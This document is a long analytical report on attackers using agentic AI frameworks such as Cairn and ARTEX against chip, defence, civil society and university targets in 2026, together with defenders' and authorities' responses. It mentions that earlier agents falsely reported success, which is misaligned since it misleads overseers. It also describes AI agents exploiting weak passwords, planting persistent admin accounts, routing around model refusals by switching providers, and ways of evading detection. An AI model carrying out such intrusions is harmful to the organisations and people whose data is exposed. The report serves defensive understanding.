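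A company that installs updates once a month would have been too late. The PaperCut campaign is therefore a more concrete warning about the speed of AI-assisted attacks than the PentAGI scans, although Riley does not connect it with PentAGI, Cairn or exploit_agent.

Google's figures suggest that defenders also had more flaws to deal with. Markovic reports that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. August may have been unusual, and the increase has no established link to agentic frameworks. Language models also produce many exploits that do not work, so defenders lose time deciding which are real.

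An operator normally gives PentAGI and Cairn a target, and the agents look for a way in, often through a flaw that others have already documented. With exploit_agent, the patch comes first, and the framework then needs websites to target. Cairn's workers are coding agents, so they could probably compare two versions of a program if an operator set that as the goal, but no published Cairn case describes this.

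Human involvement differed less than it appears from the headlines. The agents in NorForge's largest Cairn cluster also attacked shops without asking for approval at each step. They mostly looked for familiar kinds of weakness in one website at a time, whereas a new patch could trigger exploit_agent to target every website that used the affected program.

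## Cairn operations against chip, defence and civil society organisations

Unit 42's study of 12 November 2026 describes a campaign in which attackers who gave their instructions in Chinese used Cairn for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. They gained access or retrieved data at 10 of those organisations. Unit 42 thinks they were probably spies, unlike the Cairn users that Gambit and NorForge had described, who wanted money. The study is much more detailed than Google's one example of Cairn in an intrusion, which was in the US aerospace sector and had no date or known result.

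### Nineteen targets in two weeks

According to Mirko Zorz's summary of the study, seven of the targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society organisations. That leaves at least five others, which may include a US teachers' union where the attackers reached a large membership database. Unit 42 did not name any of the victims.

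Chip manufacturers rely on specialised suppliers of machines, materials and software, which may hold the manufacturers' technical documents or have a connection to their networks. Attackers who can't get into a manufacturer may therefore try one of its smaller suppliers. Human rights groups' files can contain the names of activists and sources, though these groups offer little to attackers seeking money.

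The shortest operation lasted about 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours. Duration is a poor guide to success, because a 20-minute operation could have succeeded quickly or failed early.

Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran the whole campaign, with simultaneous attempts against 19 organisations within two weeks. People working by hand would need shifts to keep even one attack going for 50 hours, and a large staff to run many at once.

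### A modified copy of Cairn

The attackers ran their own fork of Cairn on a server in Hong Kong. They had added a pack of exploitation "skills", or sets of instructions, that the public version lacks.

Gambit's Eyal Sela told Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, that Cairn is more significant than ARTEX because it "has no internal structuring for cybersecurity", which makes its approach to a task harder to predict. With this addition, the attackers in Unit 42's study gave Cairn some of that structure. If their agents used the same skills at every target, the attacks may have resembled one another more than attacks with the public version would.

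Zorz's article includes a picture of a login page on the attackers' copy. Since slabb found no login in the public version, the attackers probably added one. That would make them more careful than the operators of the open panels NorForge found.

Thirteen operations used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the three models refused the work. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) describes the GLM and DeepSeek models as open-source, so the operator could have run them where no provider could monitor their use.

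The attackers seem to have compared the models as they went. When V4 Flash failed against a target, they sometimes tried again with V4 Pro. These repeat attempts help explain why there were more operations than known targets. They also make it hard to compare the models by their results, because V4 Pro was used on some targets that had already proved difficult.

### How the agents got in

Most of the weaknesses were familiar, such as default passwords, cloud services open to the internet and old, unpatched flaws. Some websites also failed to check what a user was allowed to do. For example, a customer's records might be at a web address that ends in their customer number, and anyone who changed the number could see someone else's records. Or a registration form might accept an extra field that makes a new user an administrator.

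At an industry standards body, the agents obtained dozens of valid credentials by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. They also found a cloud storage location where anyone could change files without logging in, and overwrote a live document for a ballot on a standard. Other flaws let them log in as any customer and control the meeting and voting functions.

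Overwriting the document is odd for a spy, because a member who opens the altered file may raise the alarm. The agents may have done it only to confirm that they could write to the storage. A careful human would test that with a harmless new file. No account of the study reports that the attackers changed the result of a vote, although their access might have allowed it.

The attackers got into the teachers' union through a flaw in account creation that let them create valid sessions, so the website treated them as logged-in users. Cairn logged access to more than one million member records, about 31,000 entries in a contacts database, and staff password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. Attackers can often recover a weak password by scrambling many guesses and comparing the results with the hash.

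At a semiconductor company, the agents guessed a password for a production system (one in live use), then created administrator accounts and an API token, a key that lets a program connect without logging in each time. These might have kept working even if the company had changed the guessed password, so the attackers could have returned later. The intrusion was serious, although there is no report that the attackers took chip designs.

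The defence-policy case involved much less data. A registration function connected to a defence-policy programme was open to outsiders and exposed about 500 user records, some with US military or government email addresses. Such a list could still help an intelligence service choose people in defence policy to target with convincing fake emails.

### Logged access and confirmed theft

Jones writes that the attackers "exposed" the million member records, the largest number in the study. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that Unit 42's findings did not establish that the attackers had copied every record they accessed.

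Suppose an agent gets into a membership database, counts the members with a query, and gets 1,100,000. The agent can now truthfully record that it has access to over a million records, although it has read only that number. Copying the records would be a separate step and would usually leave traces of a large transfer. An agent could also record this without having real access, since agents in earlier tests falsely reported success.

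The union still has to assume that someone else may have its members' details. But the log is stronger evidence that the attackers found a way in than that they took all the data.

The evidence for the other cases may be firmer. EconoTimes reports that Unit 42 found the unauthorised administrator accounts and the token on the semiconductor company's production system, whereas for the union it found Cairn logs documenting access. If that wording follows the study closely, investigators at the chip company had evidence to check beyond the agents' own logs. The owner of the ballot document can also confirm whether it was overwritten.

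The total of 10 organisations includes any case where an attacker gained access or data, so it covers very different outcomes, from reading 500 email addresses to having administrator accounts on a production system. The four cases described here may not be typical of the other six.

### How much the agents did alone

Operators often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The agents then worked out which systems to examine, which weaknesses to try and what to do after a failure. The operators who attacked online shops also wrote short instructions.

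The instructions were short, but people still had to choose 19 organisations to spy on, set up the modified copy of Cairn and decide when to retry a target with another model. EconoTimes reports that the operators sometimes supplied their own research and could step in while an operation was running, but it does not report how often they did either.

One task, against a supplier of semiconductor equipment, included the addresses of the company's VPN gateways, through which staff connect to its network from outside. It also included the names of user groups and the passwords those groups shared at several sites. Because of this preparation, the agents could start with information that might otherwise have taken days to obtain, or that they might never have found.

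Zorz concludes that someone must have gathered this intelligence beforehand. That person may also have used AI, perhaps in another Cairn project whose findings the operator then copied into the new task. Either way, a break-in that began with working passwords would be weaker evidence of the agents' skill than one that began with a domain name.

In July 2026, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking threat actor who ran DeepSeek through Hermes, the same general-purpose agent that the retail attacker used. The agent looked for targets, found their weaknesses, obtained exploits and began attacks without human help, but the confirmed harm came from the actor's manual exploitation. In the Cairn campaign, by contrast, people chose the targets and the agents did most of the exploitation.

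The Cairn agents were therefore largely autonomous within an operation, but people decided whom to attack and for what purpose. Even this limited autonomy let a small team attack more organisations. Unit 42's Andy Piazza told Jones that automation means "threat actors can hit more targets faster".

### More attacks, but not more complex ones

Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of exploitation, but not its complexity. Volume is the number of attacks, and coverage is how many targets and possible weaknesses the attackers try. The four cases mostly support this view, since a competent human tester would recognise every weakness in them. The standards body best illustrates coverage, because the agents found several separate ways to cause harm there when one would have been enough.

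Later research at the company is consistent with this. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which AI agents automated intrusions across several platforms, and found that the attackers used standard tools.

On 10 September, Amazon's threat researchers found a Cairn server that anyone could read, and they attribute its use to a China-nexus actor. The operator had given the agents a list of internet addresses belonging to universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and told them to obtain "shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine. Greig reports that the operator did not choose the agents' individual steps.

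The agents spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one unsuccessful attempt. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, according to Zeljka Zorz's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). They tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations over more than six hours, but none worked.

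The agents finally got in through MONAI Label, an open-source AI program for medical images. One of its upload functions did not properly check file names, so an attacker could save a file outside the intended folder. The agents went from mapping the program's functions to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used the same flaw to take full control of the server.

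Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because its researchers found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it. The program's developers have since fixed it. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government has told its agencies to install the update.

The operator intervened in one session, after the agents had discovered the zero-day. The operator gave them a connection into a second university's network, where the same program was running, and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the attacker had used the zero-day to break into the second university and set up the connection.

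The flaw was unsophisticated. Programs have mishandled file names in this way for decades, and the agents needed no new technique to exploit it. To that extent, the case fits Unit 42's view.

The university had no patch to install, which mattered more than the simplicity of the flaw. Unit 42 recommends patching as one of the measures that still work, and patching would have stopped many of the attacks in its study. Keeping the program off the open internet might have helped the university.

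The Amazon case also suggests that testing more software can uncover new flaws. Few human attackers would spend a day on a university server and then search a specialised medical program for an unknown flaw. An agent that tries everything it finds will sometimes reach software that few people have checked.

The defenders had more time than the 11 minutes may suggest. Greig quotes Amazon's CJ Moses, who warned that an agent this fast can finish before many security teams have assessed an alert. But the final step followed a long series of failures, including thousands of login attempts, and a security team that noticed them could have acted before the agents found the flaw.

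### What CL-STA-1238 means

Unit 42 tracks the campaign against the chip, defence and civil society organisations as CL-STA-1238. CL stands for "activity cluster", a group of events that researchers have connected through shared evidence, and STA means that Unit 42 suspects the activity is state-sponsored.

The name therefore contains a judgement about motive, but it does not identify a person, company or government agency. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the campaign was "China-nexus intelligence collection". In intelligence work, moderate confidence usually means the information is credible and the explanation plausible, but other explanations remain possible. EconoTimes reports that the evidence did not confirm Chinese government involvement.

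Unit 42 based its assessment on the Chinese-language instructions, the Chinese models and the choice of targets. The language and models are fairly weak evidence of espionage. The criminals who attacked online shops also wrote in Chinese, and the one Gambit investigated used GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek models. These models are cheap and widely available, so people with no connection to China can use them too. The server in Hong Kong adds little, since customers from many countries can rent servers there.

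The choice of targets is more persuasive evidence of government involvement. Chip suppliers, defence organisations and civil society groups make more sense together as targets for a government that wants technology, military information and knowledge of its critics than for a thief. A thief could have found many organisations with more money and weaker defences than a human rights group or a defence-policy programme.

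The teachers' union fits this explanation less well. A million member records could interest an intelligence service, but a criminal could also sell them. The operator may have worked for a state and also sought private profit, or may have sold information to any buyer. Moderate confidence in the attribution allows for these possibilities, but a headline about a "China-nexus actor" can easily leave out that uncertainty.

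It is unclear whether the people behind this campaign also attacked the universities in Amazon's case. Both campaigns used Cairn in September with instructions in Chinese, but their known targets differ and nothing in the coverage connects the two campaigns.

Amazon found the university attacker's Cairn panel open without a login, which weakens Snorre's October assumption that state hackers would know how to secure one. The attacker may not work for a state, but an open panel is a poor reason to rule out espionage.

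### Why 10 of 19 is not a success rate

The study does not support using 10 out of 19, or about 53%, to estimate an organisation's chance of keeping out attackers who use Cairn. The attackers chose their targets, sometimes with information about how to get in. Unit 42 also counted at least 19 organisations, and any further targets where the attackers failed would lower the share.

The number also counts organisations, not operations. Unit 42 could not match every operation to a target, so it is unclear how many of the 25 succeeded. Dividing 10 by 25 to get a 40% success rate would assume that each break-in took one operation, but the attackers sometimes tried the same target more than once.

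If there were exactly 19 targets and each operation had one target, between 40% and 64% of the 25 operations would have succeeded. Compromising 10 organisations required at least 10 successful operations. At least nine operations must have failed against the other nine organisations, so no more than 16 could have succeeded. The range would be wider if some operations had several targets.

The sample is also small. Even if the 19 organisations had been chosen at random, the result would be consistent with a true success rate from about 30% to 75%.

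In other campaigns, a much smaller share of targets had confirmed intrusions. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. Researchers confirmed post-exploitation (activity after a break-in) at nine of them.

| Campaign | Targets | Reported successes | Share | What counted as success |
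|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-STA-1238, with Cairn | At least 19 organisations | 10 | About 53% | Unauthorised access or retrieved data |
| AIA0001, with Cairn | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 | About 8% | A break-in, largely according to the agents' records |
| Vapor Panda, with ARTEX | Over 200 organisations | 9 | Under 5% | Confirmed activity after a break-in |

The table does not rank the attackers or their tools. The ARTEX count may leave out some successful break-ins, because confirming what an attacker did inside a network is harder than finding a record of access in a log. AIA0001's operator wanted to run commands on shops' servers, which is harder than reading a list of 500 users. Campaign size probably mattered too. An operator with 19 targets can prepare for some and return to others with a stronger model, while an operator with more than 1,000 is more likely to give up on a difficult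 target.

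## How defenders and authorities have responded

The attackers in these campaigns mostly used weaknesses that security teams already knew how to fix, and the official advice reflects this. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) recommends long-established measures such as prompt updates, strong authentication and exposing fewer systems to the internet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise holds that AI gives organisations that neglect the basics less margin for error, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

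### Official warnings in November and December

CISA names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI among the frameworks it has seen threat actors use to speed up intrusions. It has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. A CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

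CISA is apparently the second organisation, after Google, to name PentAGI in connection with intrusions. This somewhat strengthens the case that PentAGI has been used in them, but CISA describes no PentAGI incident and does not break down its total by framework. It also refers readers to the October guidance from Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, so some of the names it lists may come from that guidance.

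*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) collects warnings that other governments issued in the same weeks. Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped carry out the intrusion. Italy described a system of one coordinator and five specialist agents that used each compromised machine to reach others with no direct internet connection. That system ran on DeepSeek's own agent software, not on PentAGI or Cairn. Canada's government also found agentic activity and said it might take some public web pages offline while it installed patches. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes Countershift, a six-step public campaign the FBI started to help organisations prepare for intrusions, respond faster and report them.

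### Fewer ways in

CISA's first recommendation is to limit the number of systems that outsiders can reach. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an argument by Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems that this matters more when attackers use agents. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only uniform automated scans. Agents make it practical to search any company's old programs, forgotten web addresses and archived web pages, so being small or obscure offers less protection than before. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means cutting what attackers can reach down to what people need for their work.

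Patching quickly shortens the time attackers have to use a published flaw. Delay is more dangerous now that Google has discovered exploit_agent, which turned new patches into attacks without human help. CISA advises organisations that can't patch quickly to consider taking the affected system offline.

CISA wants logins to use "phishing-resistant" multifactor authentication. Ordinary multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, often a one-time code, so a guessed password is not enough. But in the retail break-in that Gambit described, the shop stored its codes as plain text in a database the agents could read. A passkey avoids this problem because the secret stays on the user's device and the website stores only what it needs to verify the login.

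Two further measures limit the damage once an attacker is inside. Least privilege gives each account and program only the rights it needs, and segmentation divides a network so that one compromised machine cannot reach all the others. CISA recommends restricting what public-facing systems can reach internally. In the retail case, the web server could open shared storage that held the password for a second system. A stricter boundary might have confined the attacker to the first server.

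### The measures applied to the Cairn cases

The table matches each weakness in the published Cairn cases with the measure most likely to have helped. Investigators did not test these measures, so the last column is inferred from how each attack worked.

| Target | Weakness | Measure most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor company | Guessable password on a production system | Multifactor authentication |
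| Standards body | Likely passwords on many accounts | Multifactor authentication |
| Standards body | Cloud storage that anyone could change | Removing public access |
| Defence-policy programme | Registration function open to outsiders | Closing it to outsiders |
| Teachers' union | Faulty account creation | Testing and correcting the website's code |
| Online retailer | Login form that exposed the database | Correcting the code, with segmentation to limit the spread |
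| Large company in NorForge's study | Forgotten control panel with a subtle flaw | Finding and removing exposed systems |
| University in East Asia | Unknown flaw in MONAI Label | Keeping the program off the open internet |

Software suppliers' patches would probably have helped little in these eight examples, because most of the faults were in an organisation's own settings or in what looks like its own code, which no outside supplier repairs. A company that installs every update immediately could still have an open storage folder or a badly written registration form. Other attacks in Unit 42's study did use old flaws that an update would have closed.

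The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a case in which protective software on a victim's computers blocked attempts to reach the domain controllers, the servers that manage a company's Windows accounts. The agents had also listed the Windows machines that lacked one such product. Protecting most of a network may therefore not be enough if an agent can quickly find the unprotected machines.

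### Containment that does not wait for a person

When prevention fails, the defender has to cut off the intruder. Cisco Talos warns that the frameworks can work too fast for people to identify an attack, assess it and react. Roth says the delay comes from deciding how to respond, because an alert may arrive in seconds but agreeing to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

CISA advises organisations to name the people who may act during an incident, and to approve and test their actions beforehand. The person on duty can then, for example, take an online shop offline overnight without having to find a manager and ask first.

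Unit 42 goes further and recommends automated playbooks, programs that carry out a set of responses as soon as an alarm meets certain conditions. The playbooks should revoke credentials, end login sessions and isolate cloud accounts all at once, because an agent could switch to whatever access it has left if these steps happened one at a time. At the semiconductor company, for example, changing the guessed password would have left the agents' new administrator accounts and API token in place.

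Automatic containment can also cause disruption, because a false alarm could lock out staff or stop a shop from taking orders. A company could automate steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending one account, and have a named person, already authorized to do so, decide whether to shut down a production system. How much to automate also depends on the speed of the attack, because people can interrupt a break-in that takes a day but not one that takes five minutes.

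### What an agent looks like to a defender

Security teams often start with indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses an attacker has used or the fingerprints of malicious files, but these work badly against these frameworks. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) points out that ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, leaving no ARTEX program to find on the victim's machine. PentAGI and Cairn work the same way. Security teams can still check old logs against published indicators, but the attacker's behaviour is a better guide to new attacks.

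Speed is the most obvious sign of an AI agent. The study by Dekel and Fakterman covers more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026 in which attackers planted a webshell and then handed the work to an AI agent. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one campaign, the agent ran about 800 different commands during 140 minutes of activity over two days, an average of one every 10 or 11 seconds. When a human was in control, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds. A person with prepared commands could match the agent's pace for a few minutes, but would be unlikely to sustain it for more than two hours while also reading the results.

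Speed is less helpful for detection over longer periods. Another campaign lasted 12 days and included more than 8,000 commands, or about one every two minutes if the agent never paused. Short bursts of commands would stand out, but a defender who looked only at daily totals might see nothing unusual.

The timing of traffic can also reveal an agent. The Hacker News describes sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, too regular for a person to sustain. Unit 42 advises looking for several logins at the same moment and for rapid switches between refused and accepted requests, which an agent produces as it fails, corrects itself and tries again. CISA adds two signs that do not depend on timing: security tools that suddenly stop working, and outgoing connections that a system does not normally make.

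In the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman studied, the agents also left traces in their scripts, which contained section headings and notes on their reasoning. Language models often annotate code as if for another reader, but a human intruder has little reason to do so in a script for one break-in. The notes may help investigators work out what the agent was trying to do. Such annotations are weaker evidence on a network whose own staff use AI to write scripts, because the staff's scripts may look much the same.

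### Why these signs may fade

Every fork gives attackers a chance to remove the features defenders have learned to recognise. The software security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 builds of ARTEX into 11 families, some with new names and some with harmless-looking page titles, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The agents also changed their browser identification with each burst of login attempts and replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes.

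PentAGI and Cairn are easy to modify, and threat actors have already run customised versions of both. An operator could add random pauses between requests or remove the comments from generated scripts without needing a better model.

Better models could also leave fewer failed attempts, which are another sign of these tools. An agent that chooses the right approach on its second try produces far fewer log entries than one that needs fifty. The operator can then attack quietly without losing much speed, which would undermine Google's judgement that these tools give up stealth for speed.

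For now, hiding slows an agent down. One that waits several minutes between login attempts can try far fewer passwords in a night, and attackers with over a thousand targets may not want to wait. If detection forces them to slow down, defenders gain time even when they don't catch the attack. Signs connected with the attacker's aims should also stay useful for longer than signs of haste, because even a patient attacker eventually has to copy the data to steal it, and needs an account, a key or a webshell to return.

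### The withdrawal of ARTEX

Nobody has shown what would happen if VXControl or oritera withdrew their programs in response to misuse, but ARTEX is a close comparison. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026 under AGPL-3.0, the licence Cairn uses. YAC News notes that ARTEX's documentation cited Cairn as a design reference, although the two are separate projects. Like Cairn, ARTEX records its findings and progress in a shared graph.

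The FBI says malicious use had begun by August, only weeks after the release. On 8 October, Autumn-27 said in a statement that ARTEX was meant for learning, research and authorised testing, and that its author had nothing to do with the attacks. Autumn-27 also said the project would receive no more updates and would become closed source. The public code disappeared from GitHub at about the same time. GitHub shows the same "not found" page whether an owner deletes a project or makes it private, so the author may still have the code there.

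The FBI's alert, published on 13 November, concerns ARTEX, not PentAGI or Cairn. By then attackers had used ARTEX against banks, governments and many other kinds of organisation, and in some intrusions they had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI found that forks, archived copies and a commercial edition kept the program available despite its withdrawal.

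The alert's original text describes an attack on customers of a cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), from 19 November, instead refers to "attempted sign-ins" at those accounts, which is a much smaller known harm because an attempt can fail.

### Copies after the withdrawal

The Hacker News reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels in internet scanning records from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Fewer than ten new panels appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. About 4,200 were online in the final week.

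These counts don't measure the number of attackers, because many panels belong to researchers and professional testers, and a panel that moves to a new internet address counts twice. Half of the panels stayed reachable for eight days or less, which could be because people tried the program only briefly or because attackers change servers often.

The count shows that the withdrawal did not stop people from installing ARTEX. Someone published an English translation on GitHub the same day the original disappeared, and by 24 November that copy had more than 6,900 forks. The increase does not show that the withdrawal made ARTEX more popular, because news of attacks spread during the same weeks, and the program might have grown even faster if its author had kept improving it.

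Attackers also kept using the program. The Vapor Panda campaign against more than 200 organisations began on 17 October, nine days after the withdrawal, according to *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026). In late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as reconnaissance and password attacks.

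The withdrawal also left users without an official source. One ready-made copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to control the computer running it. People downloaded it about 9,000 times, and in early November researchers found 62 installations of it connected to the internet. No one has publicly reported any use of the backdoor, but a tester who ran that copy could have exposed a client's weaknesses to a stranger.

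Withdrawing PentAGI would probably achieve even less, because it has been public much longer than ARTEX and has many times as many stars. ARTEX had been public for about ten weeks and had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars. Withdrawing Cairn would not affect attackers who already run their own copy, as those in Unit 42's study did.

### Responses from developers, GitHub and model providers

Neither PentAGI nor Cairn is known to have been withdrawn, as ARTEX was. PentAGI was on GitHub's trending list in September and Cairn's project page was available in August, but most of the reports of misuse came later, and this doesn't show that the original projects were still online in December.

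Cairn's developer has responded only briefly, saying in the October post on X that harmful use was unintended. VXControl has made no known public statement about the activity Google described.

GitHub hosted the English copy of ARTEX for at least six weeks after the original disappeared, including the eleven days after the FBI alert. The copy was easy to find, and on 20 November it was gaining a new fork about every two minutes. The known coverage includes no public explanation from GitHub for keeping it up, and no report that GitHub restricted PentAGI or Cairn. Removing one popular copy might slow casual users, but it would not affect copies on other websites or on people's own computers.

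Some model providers have made misuse harder, but attackers can switch models, as the retail attacker did when Anthropic's newer ones refused. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX servers, partly because they were cheap and had no visible safeguards when the operator presented the work as penetration testing. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of model access, whose customers could be difficult for a provider to identify. Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu is known to have responded to the Cairn attacks.

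### The argument over open release

Defenders have good reasons to want these tools to be public. If an agent can scan a small shop's website for weaknesses for about $25, the owner can run that scan before a thief does. The owner may not be able to afford a full test by human experts. Open code also lets researchers learn how an attack tool behaves, as slabb did with Cairn.

Restricting the frameworks might also do little to hinder capable attackers. The NCSC found that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical threat actor could already obtain. Capable attackers could also build their own framework, as the September 2025 attackers did, or use an ordinary coding agent.

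The main argument against open release is that it makes attacks that were already possible more common by reducing the money and skill they need. The NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warned of "an avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks are available at bargain prices.

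Attackers can also use the same program more easily than defenders can. An attacker who finds a vulnerability can exploit it at once, while the owner has to confirm it, fix it and check that the fix has not broken anything else. An attacker also may not care if an agent crashes the target. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC accepts that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, but thinks they have much to gain from it.

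The frameworks are free, but running them still takes some skill. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how. He is watching for criminals who will run the frameworks for paying customers, as ransomware groups already do with their own software. Such a service would remove much of the remaining difficulty for buyers. It would also give the police an operator to arrest and servers to seize, which they do not have when thousands of people run their own copies.

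The experience with ARTEX suggests that a developer has the most influence before the first release. The developer can still choose to share the program only with known testers, though this excludes many small organisations that could use it. Once thousands of copies exist, withdrawing the original mostly affects people who rely on the developer for updates, and attackers can maintain their own copies.
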